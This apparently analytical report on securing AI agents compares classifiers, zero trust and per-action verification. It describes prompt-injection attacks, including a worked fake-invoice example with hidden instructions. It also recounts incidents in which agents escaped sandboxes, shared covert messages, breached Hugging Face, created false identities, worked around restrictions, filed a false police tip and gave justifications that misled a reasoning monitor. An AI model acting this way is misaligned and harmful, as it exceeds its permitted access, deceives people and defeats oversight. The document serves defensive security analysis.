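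Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests. Its developers had trained it on relevant text, including documents and tool results with planted instructions. Even so, it missed nearly a fifth of AgentDojo's injections and caught only 37.7% of BIPIA's.

Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request and had them judge each tool result. The models caught between 54% and 78% of injections in the agent tasks. Access to the request makes it easier to identify an instruction that does not belong, but these models did worse than the best detectors and cost more to run.

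All of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues showed that published defences that do well against fixed attacks tend to fail against attackers who adapt to them. Liu therefore treats the detection rates as upper limits. The false alarm rates do not depend on the attacker, so a company can use them more reliably to rule out a bad product. It can measure them cheaply by running a detector on its own agents' past tool results.

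### Harmful text and harmful action

Sharma and colleagues graded the text of jailbroken answers. They listed the details an unguarded model gives in answer to each question, then had a language model count how many appeared in the jailbroken answer. This is a sensible measure for a chatbot. They tested only chatbots, with preset questions, and note that their tests don't show how well the classifiers would work in other settings.

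In their bounty, a programming mistake let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response. That might reveal another paragraph in a chatbot, but in an agent it could let a whole action through, because a command that deletes a database can be much shorter than 128 tokens.

Liu's test has no agent, so a missed injection counts as a failure even though a well-trained agent might have ignored it. Testing the complete agent has a different weakness, according to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven detectors and classifiers. The attack success rate mixes the detector's performance with the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, and it leaves out the harm done by false alarms. A company needs both kinds of test to decide whether a detector is worth installing.

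Gray Swan's public competition on prompt injection came closer to measuring harm, because an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Several other benchmarks score actions. *AgentTrust* lists AgentHarm, which has more than 110 harmful tasks, and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate tools. But these benchmarks mainly measure how agents behave, so they do not isolate what an input/output classifier would have prevented.

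The missing experiment would put a filter around an agent with realistic access and give the agent harmful work that reads like any other request. The closest evidence comes from an internal exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that resembled routine instructions. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address.

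Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user intends, and when the user enters the instruction there is "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch". A better classifier might have learned to flag credentials leaving the company, but it would have had to rely on the action, because the request revealed little. Such harm is also hard to count afterwards, because when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

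A proper trial could use a copy of a company's systems and run the same tasks with and without the filter. After each run, testers would compare the databases, mailboxes and outgoing traffic with what the task should have changed. They would also need to count the legitimate tasks the filter stopped, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### How the results bear on the argument

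Premise 4, that some harmful text gets past any classifier, is well supported. Testers found at least one high-risk vulnerability in every version of the Constitutional Classifiers in the comparison. NIST reports that participants in Gray Swan's competition found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models.

The premise also depends on retrying being easy, which varies by task. Needing thirty hours of skilled work to find one flaw is a serious obstacle for someone seeking weapons information. An attacker who plants instructions in emails is more likely to succeed. If the 0.2% success rate for Opus 5 held in practice, sending one malicious email to the agent at each of 1,000 companies would compromise about two of them.

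The newer designs weaken Premise 3, that a classifier checks only at a boundary and leaves a trusted zone behind it. A probe that scores every token could also cover the text of a tool call before the call runs. However, Anthropic trained this probe to find weapons information, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stop an agent from deleting the customer table. Developers can train classifiers to review tool calls, but a detector that examines only tool results fits the premise well because it can check every incoming document without blocking any of the agent's actions.

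None of these experiments tests Premise 5, that a single miss can cause damage deep inside an organisation. The benchmarks count successful attacks without measuring how far the damage would spread, so a leaked calendar entry could count as much as a leaked customer database.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the first conclusion, that filtering at the edge will fail as the main defence of agents with internal access. The same claim would be wrong about chatbots helping novices build weapons, partly because a novice needs so many correct answers. If a jailbreak had a 60% chance of producing each detailed answer, and a weapon required ten of them, the novice would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. An attacker who wants an agent to forward one confidential file may need to succeed only once.

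## Incident reports from agents with internal access

Benchmarks measure how often attacks on agents succeed. Incident reports better show what happens afterwards, because the agents in them had real credentials, files or internet access. Each incident's relevance to the argument against filters depends on whether a classifier was running, whether there was anything for it to detect, and what the agent's access allowed it to do. In the most serious incidents, the people running the agents had deliberately switched the classifiers off.

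### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, documents and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it had found in Copilot and named EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's documents, follow the instructions and send confidential text to the outsider.

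The researchers' email got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. Later safeguards also failed, and the data left through a Microsoft web address that Copilot's rules on outside connections allowed. Copilot could read roughly whatever the employee could, so one email missed by the classifier put all of that data at risk.

Of the public cases described here, this one best fits the argument against filters. There was text to detect, a working classifier missed it, and the agent's access made the miss serious. But it was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

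### A request from the user

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had little to detect because the user had entered the request. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have sent the credentials too.

The agent could read the credentials because Claude Code runs on the employee's machine with access to its files. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked: a rule on outbound traffic that blocks the transfer regardless of the reason, and file permissions that prevent the agent from reading the credentials. Anthropic doesn't list the classifiers that were running.

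The figure of 24 in 25 comes from repeating one prompt, written by a researcher at the company that makes the agent. Another prompt might have failed every time, so the figure is not a success rate for phishing.

Staff then posted the working attack prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Because employees had posted the prompt internally, a filter on messages from outside the company would never have examined it.

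### Approved addresses

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. The virtual machine can contact only approved internet addresses. These included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained the instructions and the attacker's access key. The outbound check allowed the upload because the destination was on its list, and Anthropic says the sandbox worked perfectly even though the data got out.

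Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a set of places the agent could contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. When it approved its own service so that the model could respond, it also allowed file uploads to anyone's account.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second check, inside the virtual machine, that accepts only requests carrying the token issued for that session. It put the check there because its servers cannot distinguish a request made by Cowork from any other customer's. This complicates NIST's advice to move checks close to what they protect. Although a check beside a database can look up the current state of the data, a check beside the agent may be the only one that can establish where a request came from.

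A classifier could have detected the hidden instructions, but Anthropic does not report whether one examined the file. An administrator can guard against this kind of loss without a classifier by listing everything an account holder can do at each approved address. A code-hosting site, for example, lets people download libraries, but also open accounts, upload files and message strangers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

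In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) and later published a technical report with a detailed timeline.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers it uses in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but a package service inside OpenAI's research network fetched software from the internet for them to install. Many sandboxes used the same credentials for this service.

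The trouble began during training in May, when an agent left a note in the package service asking for a file that its task depended on but that it couldn't reach. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Their shared credentials let them do this, so they built a message board without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

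On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym obtained administrator credentials for the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not have to stop, and it continued until the agents' activity made the service fail late on 4 July.

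OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they then exploited flaws in the service that OpenAI had not known about.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. On 11 July an agent ran its own commands on one of the production workers, the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's customers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access in more than one group of servers. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

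Inside Hugging Face, the agents moved laterally in the usual way, taking credentials from one system and using them on the next. They used the company's VPN credentials to get around the network protections on its source code. Some internal checks held. One agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but the system denied its requests for a wider listing and for stored secrets. Other agents gained more access with different credentials.

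The package service was an approved opening in the sandbox, just as the SolarWinds update was an approved route into customers' networks. It also let agents leave files for other agents, which they didn't need to do to install software. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials, other secrets remained within reach. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service, and used it to become administrators again.

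Poor containment is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI had a genuine warning two weeks before the intrusion and let the test continue. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed it as serious enough.

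### Retrospective tests of the missing safeguards

OpenAI's main defence of its products is that their safeguards would have caught this behaviour. After the incident, it tested several of them:

- The systems that screen customers' cybersecurity work would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe.
- Auto-review, an option in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, has a second model examine tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.
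- With the instructions and surrounding software that Codex uses in production, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level under the simpler test instructions.
- The monitoring of models' written reasoning that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three similar cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had run the models without its usual safeguards and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to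 a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In September, Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of these cases. According to the report, auto mode, which reviews an agent's actions in Claude Code, would have blocked two.

These results are strong counter-evidence. The Hugging Face intrusion was not a failure of filtering, because no production classifier was in place. It is evidence about what lay behind a boundary, including shared credentials, a service that agents could use to reach other systems, and secrets they could pick up. In Anthropic's replays, the classifiers even did slightly better than the check on actions, though a difference of one case in three means very little.

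The tests were also unusually easy for a cybersecurity classifier because the agents were assigned to hack something. A classifier trained to recognise hacking could flag such work whether or not an agent stayed within bounds. If the assignment were innocent, such as maintaining a company's servers, the same classifier would have less evidence until an intrusion was under way.

Replaying a recorded run also does not show what the agent would have done after being blocked. It might have tried something else, and in OpenAI's case an agent that found a way through could post it for the others. In its report, OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security objective and warns against assuming that any one is fully robust. Flagging activity does not by itself stop it, as the alert of 27 June showed.

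Anthropic's newer classifier deals with some of these problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it identifies attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task denies the agent another try. Anthropic says these live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

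A different kind of monitor, which examines a model's reasoning after the run, did worse. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. An agent's own account of its actions can therefore mislead a model checking it, even when the agent is not trying to deceive.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had also switched off the model developers' cybersecurity classifiers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026.

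In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

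No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, but the boundary was of little help because the agents' permission to use the internet already covered the harmful actions. Access to a code-hosting site for downloads also let the agents propose changes and contact people, the same problem as with Anthropic's allowlist. A rule that let agents download from the site but not post to it would probably have prevented the attempt on the open-source project.

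The malicious code and the false identities contained plenty that a classifier could have detected. AISI found out on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, through its general security monitoring. The monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was resuming most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

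AISI's task instructions contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in them led the agent to conclude that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted scope, and AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating the people it targeted as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The paper warns that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, as happened with Anthropic's reasoning monitor. A rule about which sites an agent may post to avoids this problem because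 it does not depend on the agent's reasons.

### The false police tip

The agents in the July incidents had been told to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of less serious cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got past limits in their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

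The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through the form there. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

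The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The department learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

It is unclear from Anthropic's published account whether a classifier was in use. If one was, it had very little to detect, because the tip was polite and would have been a public service if true. The tip was harmful because it was false, and to detect that, a classifier would have needed the information that the sender was a program that had witnessed nothing. A check on each action could have used a much simpler rule, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent submits any form to a police force.

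Anthropic had instructed this agent never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny, these instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and the agent did something that nobody had thought to prohibit. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults addresses this weakness in lists of prohibitions. The agent also needed no internal access, since anyone can fill in a public form, so an estimate of blast radius based only on its credentials would have missed this risk.

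Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI found something similar in ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Least privilege and checks on every action both produce more refusals, and a refusal leaves a persistent agent with an unfinished task. A company that tightens its agents' permissions may therefore see more attempts to get around them. It can reduce that risk by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that it lacks the access it needs, and by ending the session if the agent keeps trying after a refusal.

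### Rates and silent successes

Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave. AISI's figures work out to about 8% of all runs and 21% of the Mythos 5 runs, but they come from one hacking challenge, with internet access, no classifiers and some faulty instructions. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files left by earlier ones. AISI also says most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

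Anthropic worked from a much larger base, expanding its search to about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found four incidents of this severity in total. That suggests they were very rare, but the 481 million transcripts include a huge number of tasks in which an agent had no opportunity to attack anyone. The count also depends on the search, since Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident, which dated from January.

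Simulations are better for comparing models because researchers can put each one in the same situation many times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI again tested with the classifiers off, so its comparison measures what the model attempts, not what would get past a filter. In a simulated challenge at Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

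Like reports of network breaches, these reports leave out attacks that filters stopped. A developer could help fill this gap by publishing how many agent actions its classifiers block and how many harmful actions reviewers find in a random sample of sessions the classifiers allowed.

Harmful incidents can also go unreported. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Developers and testing institutes keep full transcripts of their agents' work and have staff who can search them, but an ordinary company whose agent forwards the wrong file may have only a log entry for an authorised action. This difference heavily skews the published cases towards laboratories and hacking tests.

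Even a published explanation of an incident can change. In July, Anthropic said its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September after testing how the models behaved when it changed the evidence they saw.

The answers to the three questions are as follows:

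| Case | Was a classifier in force? | Was there anything for it to detect? | What did the agent's access allow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Yes, and it missed the email | Yes, instructions in the email | Reading most of what the employee could read; contacting an approved Microsoft address |
| Anthropic's phishing exercise, February 2026 | Not specified | Little, because the user entered the request | Reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them out |
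| Claude Cowork | Not reported | Yes, instructions hidden in a file | Reading the user's folder; uploading to any Anthropic account |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, switched off for the test | Yes, according to OpenAI's later tests | Using a shared package service, which agents exploited to reach other systems |
| Anthropic's three main evaluation incidents | No, switched off for the tests | Yes, according to Anthropic's later tests | Using the open internet, by mistake |
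| AISI's evaluation, July 2026 | No, switched off for the test | Yes, malicious code and false identities | Using the open internet, by design |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Not reported | Little, because the text looked harmless | Submitting forms on public websites |

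## What checking every action of an agent would require

In most of the agent incidents, the agent had permission to take the harmful step, and nothing outside the agent checked that step against its task. Verifying each action would add this check. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim in broad terms, as a zero trust system that would validate every data request, tool call and message between models before it takes effect. The hard part is deciding what to validate each call against.

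### An invoice with a changed account number

Suppose a clerk at a furniture maker asks an agent to pay this month's supplier invoices. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up orders, edit the register of suppliers, make payments and send email. The mailbox contains twelve invoices, one of which is fake.

An attacker has taken over the email account of the twelfth supplier, Harlow Timber. The attacker sends an invoice for the $8,200 the company owes Harlow, but with the attacker's account number on it. The attacker has also added instructions in small grey text at the bottom for any automated system to save the new number in the supplier register, pay the invoice, and email the payroll file and the last three months' invoices to an outside address.

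An agent that follows these instructions makes six calls. It opens the invoice, looks up Harlow's order, changes the register, pays the attacker, opens the payroll file and emails the documents.

### What a classifier lets through

An input classifier scores the clerk's request, and an output classifier scores the agent's final message, "All twelve invoices are paid". Both texts are harmless. The company could add a detector that examines tool results and might find the grey text. But even the best stand-alone detectors miss some injections, and after a miss nothing examines the agent's remaining calls.

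The attacker could also leave out the grey text and simply put a false account number on the invoice. Invoices normally contain account numbers, so there would be no instruction for the detector to find. The agent would pay the invoice as the clerk asked, and the money would go to the attacker.

Brauchler argues that guardrails are not security boundaries because they are statistical and guarantee nothing. The talk's examples include running code in an internal cloud environment, extracting administrator passwords from documents that an AI system could search, and controlling administrators' sessions. They show how serious a failure can be, but the slides don't include the number of attacks the guardrails stopped. Brauchler also says that every guardrail "can and will be bypassed", which is too strong for a filter that takes thirty hours of skilled work to beat. The plain false invoice is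 a better argument because the attacker doesn't need to bypass anything.

### What a check on identity and role lets through

Under ordinary zero trust, the agent has an account with an accounts-payable role. On each call, the decision point checks the agent's identity, the condition of its machine and whether the role permits the call. These checks block the agent from opening the payroll file, whereas the classifier would not have. But the role permits editing the register, making payments and sending email, so the attacker still gets the money and the old invoices.

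Rose and colleagues concede in section 5.3 of the NIST document that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still be able to use whatever the account is allowed to reach. They add that a thief who wants money may value an account with access to payments as highly as an administrator's. They expect a system that learns normal behaviour to catch more of this misuse. Such a system might question an email with three months of invoices attached, but a month-end payment to an existing supplier would look normal to it.

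Section 5.7 comes closer to prompt injection. There, Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into doing something the attacker isn't authorized to do. They also note that an agent may face a weaker login check than a person, such as a key instead of a second factor. They had in mind software that helps run the zero trust system itself, and they offer no specific remedy for the trick.

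*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of a "hijacked authorized agent" on research supercomputers. The agent's login succeeds because the credentials are valid, and the access check succeeds because the user has permission. Authentication establishes who is asking, but not whether the action serves the task.

The same gap can cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency responsible for cyber security, commented in August on news reports about an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

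Limiting the agent to its user's own permissions is a partial remedy. Brauchler recommends sending every operation through the user's session. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The limit would help there, because the agent has permission to delete the logs but the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. It would not help with the Harlow invoice, because the clerk is allowed to pay suppliers.

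### An identity and a limited mandate

The quickest way to get the invoice agent working is to give it the clerk's password or run it under the clerk's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, describes both practices as common and warns that they let an agent impersonate its user. If the agent paid the attacker, the payment records would show the clerk as the payer.

The Australian guidance recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. The company keeps a registry of approved agents, and its services refuse any agent or key not listed in it.

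The agent's identity still needs a link to the clerk's. Clinton describes two arrangements in which responsibility is clear. A service account does a single job with no person's identity attached, while an employee who runs an agent under their own credentials answers for the result. Responsibility becomes ambiguous when an agent carries someone's delegated identity into systems that person isn't watching, as the invoice agent does. A record naming both the agent and the clerk would at least show who delegated the work.

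The agent's authority should also be narrower than the clerk's. The clerk can pay suppliers on any working day, but the agent needs to pay only one batch. An API key, which is a kind of password for software, often gives broad access to whoever holds it until someone cancels it. NIST prefers short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and existing standards can supply much of this:

- OAuth 2.0 lets a program act for a user with a token instead of the user's password.
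- Rich Authorization Requests make the permission more specific. For this task, the token could cover payments to registered suppliers up to a total of $60,000 and expire at six o'clock.
- Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes a stolen token much less useful, because the thief also needs a matching key.

The company also needs a way to withdraw an agent's authority early. Clinton describes a switch in Claude Cowork that disconnects every user's agents from outside systems at once, even during active sessions. Withdrawing authority prevents further payments but may not recover one already made, so the company still needs to check each payment before it goes out.

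A narrow mandate is easy to write for paying an invoice because accountants know the steps. But if the clerk asks why Harlow has stopped delivering, the agent might need emails, warehouse records or the contract, and nobody knows which until the work begins. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), raises the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable.

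### A checkpoint with no way around it

The enforcement point is useless if the agent has another route to its tools, such as a file containing the bank password.

Clinton says the environment in which an agent runs should never hold a credential worth stealing. In remote Claude Cowork sessions, the agent's calls go through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds the real credential. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access controls, each service should also accept connections only from callers listed in its policy. The payment service would then accept calls from the enforcement point and reject any that come directly from the agent.

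An administrator can also remove individual actions from the agent's list of tools. Without a tool for editing the supplier register, the invoice agent could not carry out the first planted instruction directly. Clinton says an agent will never attempt an action that is missing from its list.

Withholding a tool from an agent has limits as a control. Clinton's incident-response agent at Anthropic had no tool for changing code. In November 2025 Anthropic upgraded the underlying model and changed nothing else. During an incident with no person present, the agent found the cause of the fault and used the company's chat system to ask a second agent, which could change code, to write a fix. A person still reviewed the fix before it went live.

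The invoice agent might also ask another agent to update Harlow's record. NIST mentions the Transaction Tokens specification, which aims to pass the original authorisation from agent to agent and narrow it at each step. The second agent could then not use its wider authority for a request that began as "pay the invoices".

### Five facts about each call

To judge the Harlow payment properly, the decision point needs the following information:

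- The tool is a bank payment.
- The arguments are Harlow's name, an account number, $8,200 and an invoice number.
- The task is to pay this month's supplier invoices.
- The provenance of the account number is an email from outside the company.
- The history is eleven payments totalling $41,300, none of them for this invoice.

A rule for this task could allow a payment only if it goes to the account listed in the supplier register, does not exceed the unpaid balance on the order, is the first for that invoice, and stays within the $60,000 limit. This rule would block payment of the attacker's invoice because its account number does not match the one in the register.

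The register of suppliers' bank details then becomes the attacker's best target, because changing it would make the false account number match. Changing those details is not part of paying invoices, so a rule based on the task also blocks the call that would change them.

A history of the agent's calls helps with harm spread over several of them, such as a large purchase split into small invoices. ForkLog reports that Anthropic's framework also covers chains of calls in which individually safe tools together produce a risky result.

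### Tracing where an argument came from

The register lists Harlow's account, but some payments have no trusted record to be checked against. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay an electrician who came on Tuesday, and types in the account number. An attacker's email could ask for a payment to a different "electrician". The two calls have the same form, and neither payee is in the register. With provenance, the decision point can allow the account number the clerk typed and refuse the one from the email.

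Provenance is difficult to track through a language model because an account number the model writes isn't marked with its source. Software can search the earlier text for that number and label it with the source it finds. This works when the model copies a value exactly, but it works badly for a summary or for a total that the model has added up from several invoices.

Brauchler proposes a stricter rule, under which a model deserves only as much trust as the least trusted text it has read. Once the agent opens an outside email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. An attacker can't evade this rule by rewording the email. But for a single agent, the rule would also block the eleven genuine payments, because the agent has to read the invoices to pay them.

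Brauchler therefore splits the work between two models. The first reads untrusted text and has no dangerous tools. Only the second can use those tools, and it never receives the text. In the talk's example, a shopper wants a raincoat, and the first model reads customer reviews that might contain planted instructions. The second model receives only the ID number of the recommended coat.

For the invoices, the first model could return an amount and a choice from the company's list of open orders. Software would reject anything else, so the grey text could not pass through. The account number would come from the register. The attacker could still influence the amount, since a field restricted to numbers can hold a false one, so the payment rule would still have to compare the amount with the order.

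### Refusals and records

When refusal is the default, the decision point blocks any call if it lacks a rule or a fact needed to judge it. The Australian guidance says agents should stop when a case is uncertain and refer it to a person. In this example, the clerk receives Harlow's invoice with a note that the account number does not match. The clerk can then call Harlow on the phone number in the register while the other eleven payments go ahead.

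This default makes the decision point a critical system. Rose and colleagues warn that an entire organisation could stop functioning if the decision point became unreachable. A company could let its agents continue unchecked during an outage, but that would give attackers a reason to cause one.

The log should record every call, the facts behind the decision and the result. The Australian guidance recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. It also warns that an attacker who acts through a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. An entry such as "Paid Harlow Timber $8,200" would look like the entries for the other suppliers. An auditor would have more to investigate if the entry also showed that the account number came from an email.

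Even a complete log is of little use if nobody acts on it. Pomerium says Anthropic's framework recommends measuring how long anomalies go unnoticed and what share of alerts staff investigate. Target's security team would have done poorly on both measures.

### The six calls compared

The table assumes that the agent tries to follow all the planted instructions.

| The agent's call | Input/output classifier | Zero trust based on identity and role | Per-action verification with provenance |
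|---|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice | Allows it, unless an added detector finds the grey text | Allows it | Allows it and labels the contents as coming from outside |
| Look up Harlow's order | Does not check | Allows it | Allows it |
| Change Harlow's account in the register | Does not check | Allows it, because the role includes editing the register | Refuses, because the task does not include this change |
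| Pay $8,200 to the new account | Does not check | Allows it | Refuses, because the account does not match the register |
| Open the payroll file | Does not check | Refuses, because the role does not cover payroll | Refuses, because the task does not need it |
| Email documents to the outside address | Does not check | Allows it, because the role includes sending email | Refuses, because the address came from the invoice |

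Checking every action still lets some fraud through, because the checks are only as reliable as the company's records and the people it trusts. If an employee had already accepted the false account number last month, the register would confirm it. A dishonest supplier could bill for an order it never delivered, and the invoice would match unless the rule also required a delivery record. The clerk could also be working with the attacker and enter the false number.

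The design can also refuse legitimate invoices. If a genuine supplier adds $40 for delivery, the invoice exceeds the unpaid balance on the order, and the clerk has to deal with it.

### Who writes the rules

Someone must translate a task such as "pay the invoices" into a policy. Li and colleagues let users write the rules themselves, choose a template for a common kind of work, or have a language model derive the rules from a description of the task.

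A model that writes the rules before the agent starts work needs only the clerk's request, so the attacker's email cannot influence it. But the request doesn't mention orders, registered suppliers or spending limits, so the model has to supply these and may make the rules too loose or too strict. Even good rules can miss attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests, the rules alone detected 75% of attacks.

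Rules also fail on work that nobody foresaw. One supplier may send a credit note instead of an invoice, another may bill in euros, and Harlow may really have changed banks. A strict policy stops all three. It should stop the change of bank until someone has confirmed it, but stopping the other two only delays ordinary work.

Frequent delays create pressure to loosen the policy. In another scenario from the Australian guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

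Anyone who can edit the policy can defeat it. Rose and colleagues warn in section 5.1 that an administrator with access to the rules could make unapproved changes or damaging mistakes, and they advise logging and auditing every change. The Australian guidance says agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

### A model as the judge

A reviewing model could handle the credit note and the euro invoice without a new rule. It might also flag a timber supplier's bill for office chairs, which the company's rules may not cover.

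But the email that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer. Brauchler's slides show untrusted text passing from the first model to any "watchdog" model that reads it. Brauchler also argues that safe and dangerous inputs are not separate classes. "Please use our new account" could come from Harlow after a change of banks or from an attacker, and a reviewer that has only the email cannot reliably tell which.

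The company could show the reviewer only the task, the proposed call and the source of each argument, and withhold the email so that the grey text never reaches the reviewer directly. Some of the attacker's words might still arrive inside an argument, such as a payment reference that reads "account change approved by the finance director". The reviewer would also lose context it might need to assess an unusual but legitimate invoice.

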